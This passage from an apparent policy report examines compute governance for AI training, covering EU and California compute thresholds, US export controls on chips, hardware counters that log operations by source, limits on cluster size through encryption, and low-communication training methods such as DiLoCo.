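- If it modified another company's model that had taken 9 × 10^24, it used 34% of the original compute. The modifier becomes a provider, and with the earlier operations included the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.
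- If it modified another company's model that had taken 2 × 10^25, it used only about 16%. By the one-third criterion the modifier does not become the provider, although the model is well above the threshold.

In the second case, most of the operations took place on chips that the modifier may never have owned. The closed-set budget has this gap too. An authority could correctly limit a set of chips to 10^25 operations, and the resulting model could still have a higher legal total, because that total includes the earlier training of the weights it started from.

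When a provider develops its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. The compute total starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives the model its general abilities, and includes later development, even after release. A total that was accurate on release day can therefore become too low.

Some legal duties depend on how much computing a developer plans to use, which a counter cannot measure. A European provider has to estimate its compute before a large training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing the person "intends to use".

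The current European system asks providers to supply the missing information themselves. One of the European Commission's two methods for estimating compute is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. For the single large run in the example, this gives 10,000 × 7.8 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25. For one of the ten small runs, N is 1,000 and the answer is a tenth as large. The formula gives the right answer because the provider has already decided which chips and which days belong to the model. Secure meters could replace H × U with a measured rate, but the provider would still choose N and L.

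The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Counting every operation exactly would therefore add little for a cooperative company, and most of the uncertainty that matters is about what to include in the total.

California may change its definition. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it, starting by 1 January 2027. A mechanism with the counting rule permanently built into the chip could soon be applying an outdated definition. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to another possible change. Existing thresholds attach no duties to inference, the use of a finished model, although a developer can sometimes make up for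 less training by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. If a future law counted some of that inference, the legal totals would change without any change in the chips' counter readings.

### Export controls and the sum of many chips

American export controls are the best evidence of what happens when a government limits single chips because it is worried about what many chips can do together. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. The main chip control covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold for data exchange as 600 gigabytes a second, totaled over all inputs and outputs to chips other than memory.

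The limit on data exchange applied to each chip, but it made sense mainly as a way to hinder clusters. Nvidia designed chips to stay below it. The A800 was a version of the A100 with links slowed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and the H800 was a version of the H100 with links slowed from 900 to 400. Both kept the full speed of the originals for the arithmetic used in AI training.

The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model on H800s. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used 2,048 of them. The model activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The main run took 2.66 million chip-hours, about 54 days. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, not far below the rate in the example.

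Achieving this result took DeepSeek's engineers extra work. Part of the model consists of many small sub-networks spread over different servers, and only a few of these sub-networks process each token. The engineers restricted each token to at most four servers, wrote their own communication software and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run it. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit.

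The 2022 limit therefore hindered training, but it did not cap the size of a run. It affected only the fast links inside each server. The network between servers supplied each chip with about 50 gigabytes a second, already far below the limit, and the rule did not restrict how many servers a buyer could connect. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence about much larger runs, since its 3.3 × 10^24 training operations are only a third of the European threshold and communication becomes harder as clusters grow.

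In October 2023, before DeepSeek released the model, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that interconnect bandwidth would no longer be a criterion for restricting chips. The Bureau kept the earlier performance threshold, measured as a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and made exceeding it sufficient for restriction. It also added a threshold for performance density, roughly the performance per unit of chip area, because otherwise a manufacturer could divide one powerful design into several smaller chips, each below the performance threshold, and a buyer could recombine them.

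The new rule still applied to each chip separately. It made the permitted chips weaker, so a buyer needed more of them to reach the same total. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed far fewer operations a second than the H800 but had links of 900 gigabytes a second, because the rule no longer restricted link speed. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A buyer with six times as many chips, and enough power and networking for them, could in principle make up the difference.

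Huawei has done something similar with its own chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C processors over optical links. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it that April with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the peak speed of one of Nvidia's, around 780 trillion operations a second against 2,500 trillion. The whole Huawei system reaches about 300 quadrillion against Nvidia's 180 quadrillion, because it has more than five times as many chips. It also uses roughly four times as much electricity. The speeds are theoretical peaks and don't measure how well either system would train a large model.

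Ansari lists several things that export controls assume but do not provide, including the ability to stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips. The controls may still satisfy a government that wants its rival to pay for more chips, electricity and engineering, and the Huawei and DeepSeek cases both show such costs. A law with a threshold of 10^25 operations needs something stricter, because a training run can cross the threshold even if the controls make it more expensive.

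American policy has since moved toward limits on quantity. In January 2026 the Bureau began considering licences to sell the H200 to China case by case. According to Tang and Tran, one condition is that total shipments to China must not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Some researchers estimate that this would allow just under a million chips. The condition limits a total, as the closed-set budget does, but it is a total of chips and is not tied to any training run. A million chips at the rate in the example would perform 3.1 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, about three hundred times the European threshold. The licences also require exporters to identify the users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Tang and Tran expect these requirements to be difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

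## Counting operations along the data that passes between chips

Chips that train one model have to exchange data, and Petrie and Aarne propose a counter that sends a record of past work along with that data. A device beside each chip attaches a log of earlier operations to everything the chip sends, and the receiving chip's device merges that log into its own. The log attached to a finished model then covers every chip whose results could have reached the model, information that separate meters lack.

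In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* listed a device on the accelerator's data path, checks on the maximum number of operations, and verified timestamps for inputs. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described "receipts" that pass from chip to chip with each intermediate result. A verifier could trace these receipts back to the random numbers that training starts from. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 paper added a specific algorithm.

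### The interlock

The interlock sits on the data path and lets the guarantee processor read all data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator. Unlike a meter, it can record where the chip's inputs came from and where its results went. It can do this while treating the accelerator as a black box, so chip companies would have to share less of their designs.

An interlock could be a circuit on the accelerator, a small chip beside it, part of its memory or a separate relay on the network. The closer it is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's data rates at about 3 terabytes a second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network.

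They consider the network card the most promising place for an interlock, because outside companies could build the card and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary. But chips in one server exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. An interlock on the card would therefore need an enclosure around the whole server, and the log would record the server as a single source. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie suggests instead placing a chip beneath the accelerator's memory stacks, where it could observe memory traffic directly and recheck random samples of the calculations and data transfers.

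Ansari points out that nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through such a device.

### One entry for each source

The counter works as follows:

1. The operator switches the chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identity and starts a log with a single entry, which shows zero operations for that identity.
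3. While the chip works, the interlock keeps this entry up to date. It can use the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use.
4. When the chip sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front of them.
5. The receiving interlock reads the log and adds any sources that are new to it. For a source it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If L_k(j) is the count for source j in the log of chip k, then on receiving data from chip i, chip k's interlock sets

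L_k(j) = max(L_k(j), L_i(j))

for every source j. The number of operations behind the chip's current data is at most the sum of all the entries, Σ_j L_k(j).

Petrie and Aarne use an example to show why the log needs separate entries. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

| Event | Single running tally | Log by source | Sum of the log |
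|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B: 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |

The single tally counts A's first 2,000 operations twice. If the chips then passed the result back and forth without doing any more work, the tally would rise to 8,000, 13,000 and 21,000, and would pass 10^25 after about a hundred messages. Chips in a training run exchange far more messages than that. Keeping only the larger of two tallies would undercount the work. If ten thousand chips did equal amounts of work and sent their results to one chip, that chip's tally would equal the work of just one chip.

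The log has the same structure as a vector clock, a method that Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in 1988 for programs running on several computers without a common clock. Each computer keeps a list of event counts, with one entry per computer. It attaches the list to its messages and merges incoming lists by keeping the higher count for each entry. The entry for computer j then gives the number of events on j that could have influenced the present state through a chain of messages. Petrie and Aarne's log counts operations instead of events, and it gains entries as new sources appear.

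For each source, the log stores a 16-byte session identity and a 12-byte count, which can go up to about 8 × 10^28. A log with a million sources takes 28 megabytes, or roughly 30 in Petrie and Aarne's estimate. They consider this small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log's size would matter more for chips that share each matrix, because they exchange smaller messages many times a second and would send the log with every one. Treating each 72-chip rack as one source would cut the log for a million chips to about 400 kilobytes.

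Restarts also lengthen the log, because every power cycle creates a new identity. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on about 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If the operator had power-cycled every chip after each interruption, the log would have gained about 7.5 million entries, or 210 megabytes. Interlocks could presumably combine the entries of finished sessions, whose counts can no longer change, as long as they all did so in the same way.

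A chip often starts sending data before it has finished calculating all of it, so the log at the front of a message may be out of date by the time the message ends. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record a slightly higher count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip reaches that count before the message ends. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the outgoing message is complete, so that the incoming data cannot affect it. The resulting error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count rather than adding successive counts. Allowing for one second of work on each of ten thousand chips, at 10^15 operations a second, would add 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold.

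### What the total means

The sum of the log is an upper bound on the earlier operations that could have influenced a piece of data. In the earlier example, ten thousand H100s each perform 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. If they train one model, all of them contribute to the averaged gradient at every step, so each log soon has ten thousand entries and the final sum is 3.1 × 10^25. If they form ten separate groups, each log has a thousand entries and a sum of 3.1 × 10^24. The logs therefore distinguish two cases that the meters could not tell apart.

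The log can also be used to enforce a limit. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, a secure processor could block its chip from combining intermediate results if their total operation count would exceed a threshold, and trusted owners could hold licences for a higher threshold. Nobody would have to divide a budget among chips in advance. All ten small runs could finish, while the single large run would stop at 10^25 operations, however many chips it used. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors could also reduce the log to a signed statement that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations.

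The bound can be much too high because the interlock records that data arrived, but not whether they affected the result. If one of the ten groups sends another a single test score, the second group's log gains a thousand entries and its sum roughly doubles, even if the developer ignores the score. The log also counts earlier work on the same chips. If ten thousand chips spend a week answering users' questions at 10^15 operations a second and then start training without a power cycle, the new model's log begins at 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer can explain such entries if the log only informs a regulator, but the entries can stop a permitted run if the log is used to enforce a limit.

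The log follows physical influence, so it also differs from the totals that the law defines.

| Operations | Log by source | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Making private synthetic data that the model trains on | Included | Included |
| Rejected samples from a chip that never sends anything | Left out | Included |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Included | Left out |
| Failed experiments whose results reach the training chips | Included | Left out |
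| Training a "parent" model for distillation | Included if its log is attached | Left out |
| Earlier training of another company's weights | Included if its log is attached | Generally included |

Petrie and Aarne mention a possible exception to their bound. If a chip tries to generate useful training examples, fails and sends no message, its work never enters another log. If it sends even one successful example, the log entry for that example covers all the failures up to that point.

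In some ways the log fits the legal definition better than a meter does. Data that leave the cluster can carry a signed certificate containing the full log. If a company stores a model's outputs in March and trains on them in July, the certificate lets the July total include the March operations. If it trains two models on one private dataset, the operations behind the dataset appear in both logs, as the guidelines require. If it later combines two pieces of data that share some sources, the matching identities prevent double counting.

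### Data from outside

A log covers only work done on chips with interlocks. Training text, users' messages and files from older computers have no log. If the interlock assumed that such data took zero operations to produce, someone could bring in the results of an earlier or parallel run as ordinary data, and the count would restart at zero. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues called this an open problem, though probably a solvable one.

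Petrie and Aarne would also log the outside data. The interlock calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and logs it with the amount of data as another source. That entry then needs an explanation. In the first of two remedies, an auditor inspects the data, confirms that people produced it, and publishes a matching hash. The auditor could check a random sample and trace where it came from.

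Sampling can work well when the suspicious part is large. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the formula for a similar check. If a share p of the records is false, k random samples include at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, while 20 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 80 terabytes. If the weights were hidden among the text, each random sample would have about a 1 in 80 chance of containing part of them, and 240 samples would give a 95% chance of selecting some. The auditor would still have to recognise the sampled data as weights.

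Text from another AI model would be harder to identify than weights, since it can look like human writing. The test is also stricter than European law, which doesn't count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A large collection of web pages now probably contains some AI-generated text, so an auditor applying the guidelines would need to find out where each part came from and whether it was public.

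The second remedy is a delay, which does not require knowing what the data are. The auditor confirms only that the hash existed a certain time ago, or the operator shows that the hash had appeared in a public blockchain by then. New results from one run would therefore have to wait before they could enter another run.

Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts any run at 10^26 operations and delays outside data by three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 through a series of runs would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting adds up to 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 12 days for each run and about 31 months in all, compared with less than four months without the delay. Ten thousand such chips would need 65 months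 instead of 38, so the delay slows the largest clusters most, proportionally. The chips could work on other models during the delays, so the system would slow each model without reducing the total training an operator could do.

Petrie and Aarne think that even a few seconds of delay could be enough against two groups of chips that try to work on one model at the same time, and an interlock with a large memory could impose it without an auditor. This assumes that the groups have to exchange data often. If they need to exchange updates only once an hour, a five-second delay takes up about 0.1% of their time.

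Delaying incoming data for months would work better for a fixed collection of text than for a live service. A chatbot has to read a user's message at once, and some forms of training rely on fresh feedback from people or websites. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data enter without an explanation or a long wait, but would log the running total. The permitted total would have to stay well below the size of a model's weights.

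### Declaring the whole computation

The log reduces each chip's history to one number, so a regulator cannot use it to tell training from a test or a repeated calculation. Petrie and Aarne describe a more detailed alternative in which developers declare a computation graph. The graph lists every operation on every block of data, including transfers between chips, and shows which results fed into which later steps. The guarantee processor could check the graph by repeating a random part of each calculation, and the interlock could check the transfers.

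A developer could declare the graph in advance or step by step. Advance declaration lets the processor check a whole job before it starts, but it doesn't suit models such as DeepSeek-V3, which select the sub-networks for each token during the calculation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, also limits advance checking, because it implies that no general method can answer every question about a program's behaviour from its code alone. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, and the problem doesn't arise if the processor records each operation as the chip performs it.

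The main difficulty is the graph's size. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If each chip runs ten kernels a second and each takes a kilobyte to describe, the graph for 100,000 chips grows by 1 gigabyte every second. Over 90 days it would reach nearly 8 petabytes (8 million gigabytes), too much for any chip to keep its own copy. The log by source for the same cluster would need 2.8 megabytes. Ten kernels a second is a rough guess and probably low, since many kernels finish in less than a millisecond.

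Many processors would therefore have to analyse the graph together, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the model. A regulator could then, in principle, calculate the total as the law defines it, leaving out repeated calculations and tests, and update the rule without changing the hardware. Petrie and Aarne recommend the step-by-step version as the main research goal. They estimate 20 person-years for a language to describe the operations and a system to check them, and another four for tools that translate existing programs. The graph would still need an audit or a delay for data from outside.

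### Who could falsify the count

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The log by source also needs a meter on every chip or server, and on-chip metering is still at the research stage.

A false meter reading hides the work of only one chip, but a compromised interlock can hide more. In a cluster of ten thousand chips, an interlock that understates its own chip's work lowers the total by at most a ten-thousandth. It could also delete other chips' entries, though this has no effect if the same entries reach the receiver by another route, because the receiver keeps the highest count. But if the compromised interlock is on the only route between two groups of chips, an entire group's work can disappear from the log. The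 count therefore depends on every interlock that passes data on, and on no unmonitored connection bypassing them. Network switches that perform calculations on passing data, such as adding gradients together, need the same protection as accelerators.

The rule of keeping the highest count also means that an interlock reporting a false, very high count for another chip would permanently raise the total and could halt a compliant run. Each source could sign its own entry to prevent this, but a typical 64-byte signature would increase the log for a million sources from 28 to 92 megabytes.

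The local counters also matter because an interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box can measure its traffic but not its arithmetic. Without a reliable counter, the interlock could count operations as if the chip always ran at its peak speed. For a thousand H100s over 90 days, the 16-bit peak gives 7.7 × 10^24 operations, about two and a half times the true figure but still below the European threshold. The 8-bit peak is twice as high and would give 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the interlock would also need evidence of which number format the chip used.

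Rival states can rely on the count only if both trust how the interlocks are designed and made. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for verifying chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design avoids processors that both sides must trust. Each side supplies some of the equipment at the data centre's boundary, and passive optical splitters give the other side a copy of the signals to check. The verifier receives hashes of all traffic entering and leaving, and can later require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

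Nobody has yet tested that design in hardware, and it depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues leave counting operations inside the data centre to other methods. Their hashes could give a log organised by source an independent record of outside data, but the design does not restrict what incoming data can contain, because users' messages and files vary too widely.

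The auditor of outside data is the only part of Petrie and Aarne's scheme that better hardware cannot replace. An auditor who wrongly certifies a dataset, through error, bribery or government pressure, removes from the count all the computing used to produce it, even if every interlock works correctly. An auditor who only certifies dates has less power, because a public record can confirm when a hash appeared.

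## Limiting how many chips can work together

A government could limit how many chips work together instead of counting what they compute. If a group has at most K chips and each performs at most r operations a second, a training run that stays within the group for t seconds satisfies

C ≤ K × r × t.

A thousand of Nvidia's H100s, each running at the rate used earlier of about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer can wait that long, so a limit on cluster size slows a large run but does not cap its total computation. Even this weaker guarantee requires a clear boundary around the group that nothing useful to another group's training can cross.

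### How rules define a cluster

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, set such a boundary in its rule on reporting large clusters. The rule covered any cluster that was in a single data centre, was connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Ansari gives the same figures for speed and networking. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or about half as many at their 8-bit peak.

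Because the threshold applied only to single sites, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centres would have been below it at both, by the 16-bit figure, even if it trained one model on all 120,000. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances between them. A main reason companies train this way is that few single sites can supply enough electricity.

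Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose a far lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

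| | Executive Order 14110 | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^20 operations a second | 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second |
| Memory | No threshold | 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough on its own |
| What makes chips one cluster | A single site and links above 100 gigabits a second | A shared site, or links between servers above 25 gigabits a second, or a shared workload |
| What the owner must do | Report the cluster | Keep it in a monitored facility |

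The draft's speed threshold is about six thousand times lower than the order's. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs at eleven times the draft's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s partly by working back from their limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

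An inspector can check whether chips share a building and how fast their links are. The draft's third test, whether chips are "networked to perform workloads together", covers distant machines on slow links, which the executive order missed. But applying this test requires knowing what the chips are computing, which chip records don't show. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections and on moving chips into known buildings because they think today's chips are not secure enough to be controlled remotely.

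### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Engineers have proposed two ways to build a size limit into the hardware. The RAND report that described offline licensing also introduced one of them, the fixed set, which is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorise each to connect only to the others. A small protected circuit called a root of trust would check the pod for altered firmware or additional chips, and disable the pod's chips if it found either. The American export limit of 2022 also restricted link speed, but it let a buyer connect any number of the slower chips.

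A slow external link is a serious obstacle to ordinary training. The gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Chips in the same server can exchange that much over NVLink in less than a second, but a 25-gigabit link needs 46 seconds. In data-parallel training, groups of chips exchange gradients after every step. A step often takes only a few seconds, so two pods joined by such a link would spend most of their time waiting for gradients.

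This design complicates repairs. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, as they did in Meta's Llama 3 training run, but the pod is built to accept only its original chips. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

Their alternative, the adjustable cap, gives each chip a cryptographic identity. Chips authenticate each other before they exchange data, and each chip refuses to communicate with more than a set number of others. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that number. The chips check this limit periodically and cut connections if the authority has lowered it. The same hardware could then serve both a university permitted to connect a hundred chips and a developer permitted to connect a hundred thousand.

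However, a cap on each chip's partners does not by itself limit the cluster's size. Developers often average gradients by arranging chips in a ring, where each chip receives partial sums from one neighbour and passes them on to the next. Ten thousand chips can do this with two partners each. In graph theory terms, the cap limits a chip's degree (the number of its direct connections), while the rule concerns the connected component (everything that a chain of connections can reach).

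Giving each chip a fixed list of permitted partners avoids this problem. If every chip in a group of K accepts only the other K − 1 members, no chain of permitted links leads out of the group, so the rule on each chip limits the cluster to K chips. An adjustable cap must also use such lists, unless the authority knows the whole graph of permitted links.

### Why network equipment cannot measure the cluster

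Suppose two groups of 500 servers each have their own tree of switches, and a technician runs a cable between the two top switches. This joins the groups into one cluster of 1,000 servers, but only those two switches are directly connected to a new device. The host CPUs, network cards and lower switches all have the same neighbours as before. A switch forwards data by looking up which port leads towards an address, and it doesn't need a map of everything beyond that port.

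Management software can assemble such a map. Nvidia's UFM maps networks, and its DCGM monitors the GPUs across a cluster. But a regulator would have to trust the operator who runs the software, and O'Gara and colleagues add that data centres combine different layouts and suppliers whose tools vary.

Encryption removes much of the need for a map. If every chip encrypts what it sends, a new cable between two groups carries nothing useful unless the chips at the other end have the right keys. Whoever distributes the keys therefore decides which chips can work together, regardless of the cabling.

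### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure for their guarantee processors:

1. The operator declares a graph that lists every device by its ID and every pair in which one device may send data to the other.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from a central authority that has to approve the request or from a table stored locally.
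4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its private key. It can also check that the authority approved the sender.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The procedure uses public keys only at the start because they are slow. After that, the chips use session keys, which are symmetric (the same key encrypts and decrypts) and fast enough for the constant traffic of a training run. Each sender has one session key for all its recipients, so ten thousand chips need ten thousand keys, whereas a separate key for every pair would require about 50 million. But a compromised device could read or forge messages from any sender whose key it holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest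 that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a fingerprint of their past messages, which would expose forgeries.

The choice in step 3 determines whether the procedure can limit the cluster. With central approval, the authority receives the graph before work begins, so it can count how many chips are reachable from any chip through permitted links. It can also attach a time limit or a bandwidth limit to its approval. It has to keep a record of earlier approvals, because a single new link between two groups of 600 chips creates a cluster of 1,200. The authority is therefore the aggregation layer in this design.

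With local lookup, a chip confirms that its partner is genuine by checking a stored table, which would typically come from the manufacturer. Nvidia already supplies something similar for checking attestations on isolated networks. Chips can then form a cluster without contacting anyone, so no outsider learns its size, and an operator can connect any number of genuine chips. To limit the cluster, the authority would have to give each group of chips a table listing only its own members, which would fix the cluster's membership.

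Central approval reduces privacy, because the authority learns how a company arranges its clusters. It also makes companies dependent on the authority, since nobody can start a new job or replace a failed chip if it stops responding. Petrie and Aarne think the reporting could help with international coordination. They also point out that central approval reduces the amount of public-key cryptography needed, which could matter in very large clusters where every chip communicates with every other.

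The encryption itself appears affordable. Petrie and Aarne estimate its cost as a share of an H100's computing power, using AES-GCM, a common method that both hides data and reveals changes to them. It takes roughly 75 operations per byte, about 50 to encrypt and 25 to authenticate. NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so encrypting all NVLink traffic would take

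(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's capacity. Traffic on the connection that leads to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and traffic to and from memory about 11%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could lower them. The H100 already has such a circuit for its connection to the host CPU. O'Gara and colleagues expect that the NVLink ports would need their own.

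### What rack-scale attestation covers

Chip companies have a commercial reason to build much of this. Confidential computing protects a customer's data and models while they are in use, even from the company that runs the data centre, and for large models that protection has to cover many chips. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its Blackwell chips might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details. In January 2026 it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection among them and is the first to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

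The rack has since entered production. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Attesting a whole rack is harder than attesting one chip, because the verifier needs evidence that dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches form a single trusted system. In June, a speaker at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, described this challenge and Nvidia's method for extending the protection across several servers.

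Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes attestation as a way to verify that computing equipment is trustworthy. At the scale of a rack, a verifier could use it to confirm that certain chips are genuine, run approved firmware, and belong to one protected system. That evidence would be equally valid whether the rack trained a small model alone, helped train a large model as one of a hundred racks, or answered customers' questions. A regulator would therefore need other evidence of any training run the chips were part of.

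Confidential computing also gives the customer control of the keys. The customer checks the chips' attestation before releasing data to them, as protection against the data-centre operator. A cluster limit restricts both the customer and the operator, so a regulator could not let either decide which chips receive keys. Nvidia's racks could provide the encryption circuits and device identities, but someone would still have to add an authority that counts chips and refuses keys.

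### Training with little communication

Limits on cluster size work best if the chips training a model need fast links. Since 2023, researchers have greatly reduced how much data distant groups of chips must exchange. Their best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in November 2023.

In DiLoCo, M groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model, as in data parallelism. But instead of averaging gradients after every step, each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. If all groups start a round with parameters θ, and group m finishes it with θ_m, they then calculate the average change,

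Δ = (1/M) × Σ_m (θ − θ_m).

A second procedure, called the outer optimiser, treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. It also carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than averaging the copies. Every group then begins the next round from the updated parameters. The groups exchange data once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. Kryś and colleagues put the reduction for methods of this kind at a factor of up to about 500.

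The original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, but later experiments used much larger ones. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on servers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run in which up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google, presents a successor in which no group has to wait for the others. The table gives the number of operations, calculated with the usual formula.

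| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 18% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, test with 5 billion parameters | April 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | None, if no chips fail |

INTELLECT-1's groups trained separately for 38 minutes at a time and then took about 8 minutes to synchronise. In the Covenant run, each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, although the model was seven times as large. Most of the improvement came from compression. Each participant sent only the largest changes, in a coarse number format, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. It added the remainder to its next update.

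Google's experiment is the best controlled of the three, because the researchers trained the same model on the same data by both methods. The conventional model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on vision tests. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 69.8 and 58.8, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two methods also performed about equally in shorter runs of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers mainly wanted to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, their eight-group system did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for conventional training. The real runs used only about a thousand chips.

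The Covenant model is harder to judge. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the Covenant model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models used different training data and methods, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of slow links. INTELLECT-1 reached only 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the smaller LLaMA-2-7B reached 41.7% with somewhat more computation.

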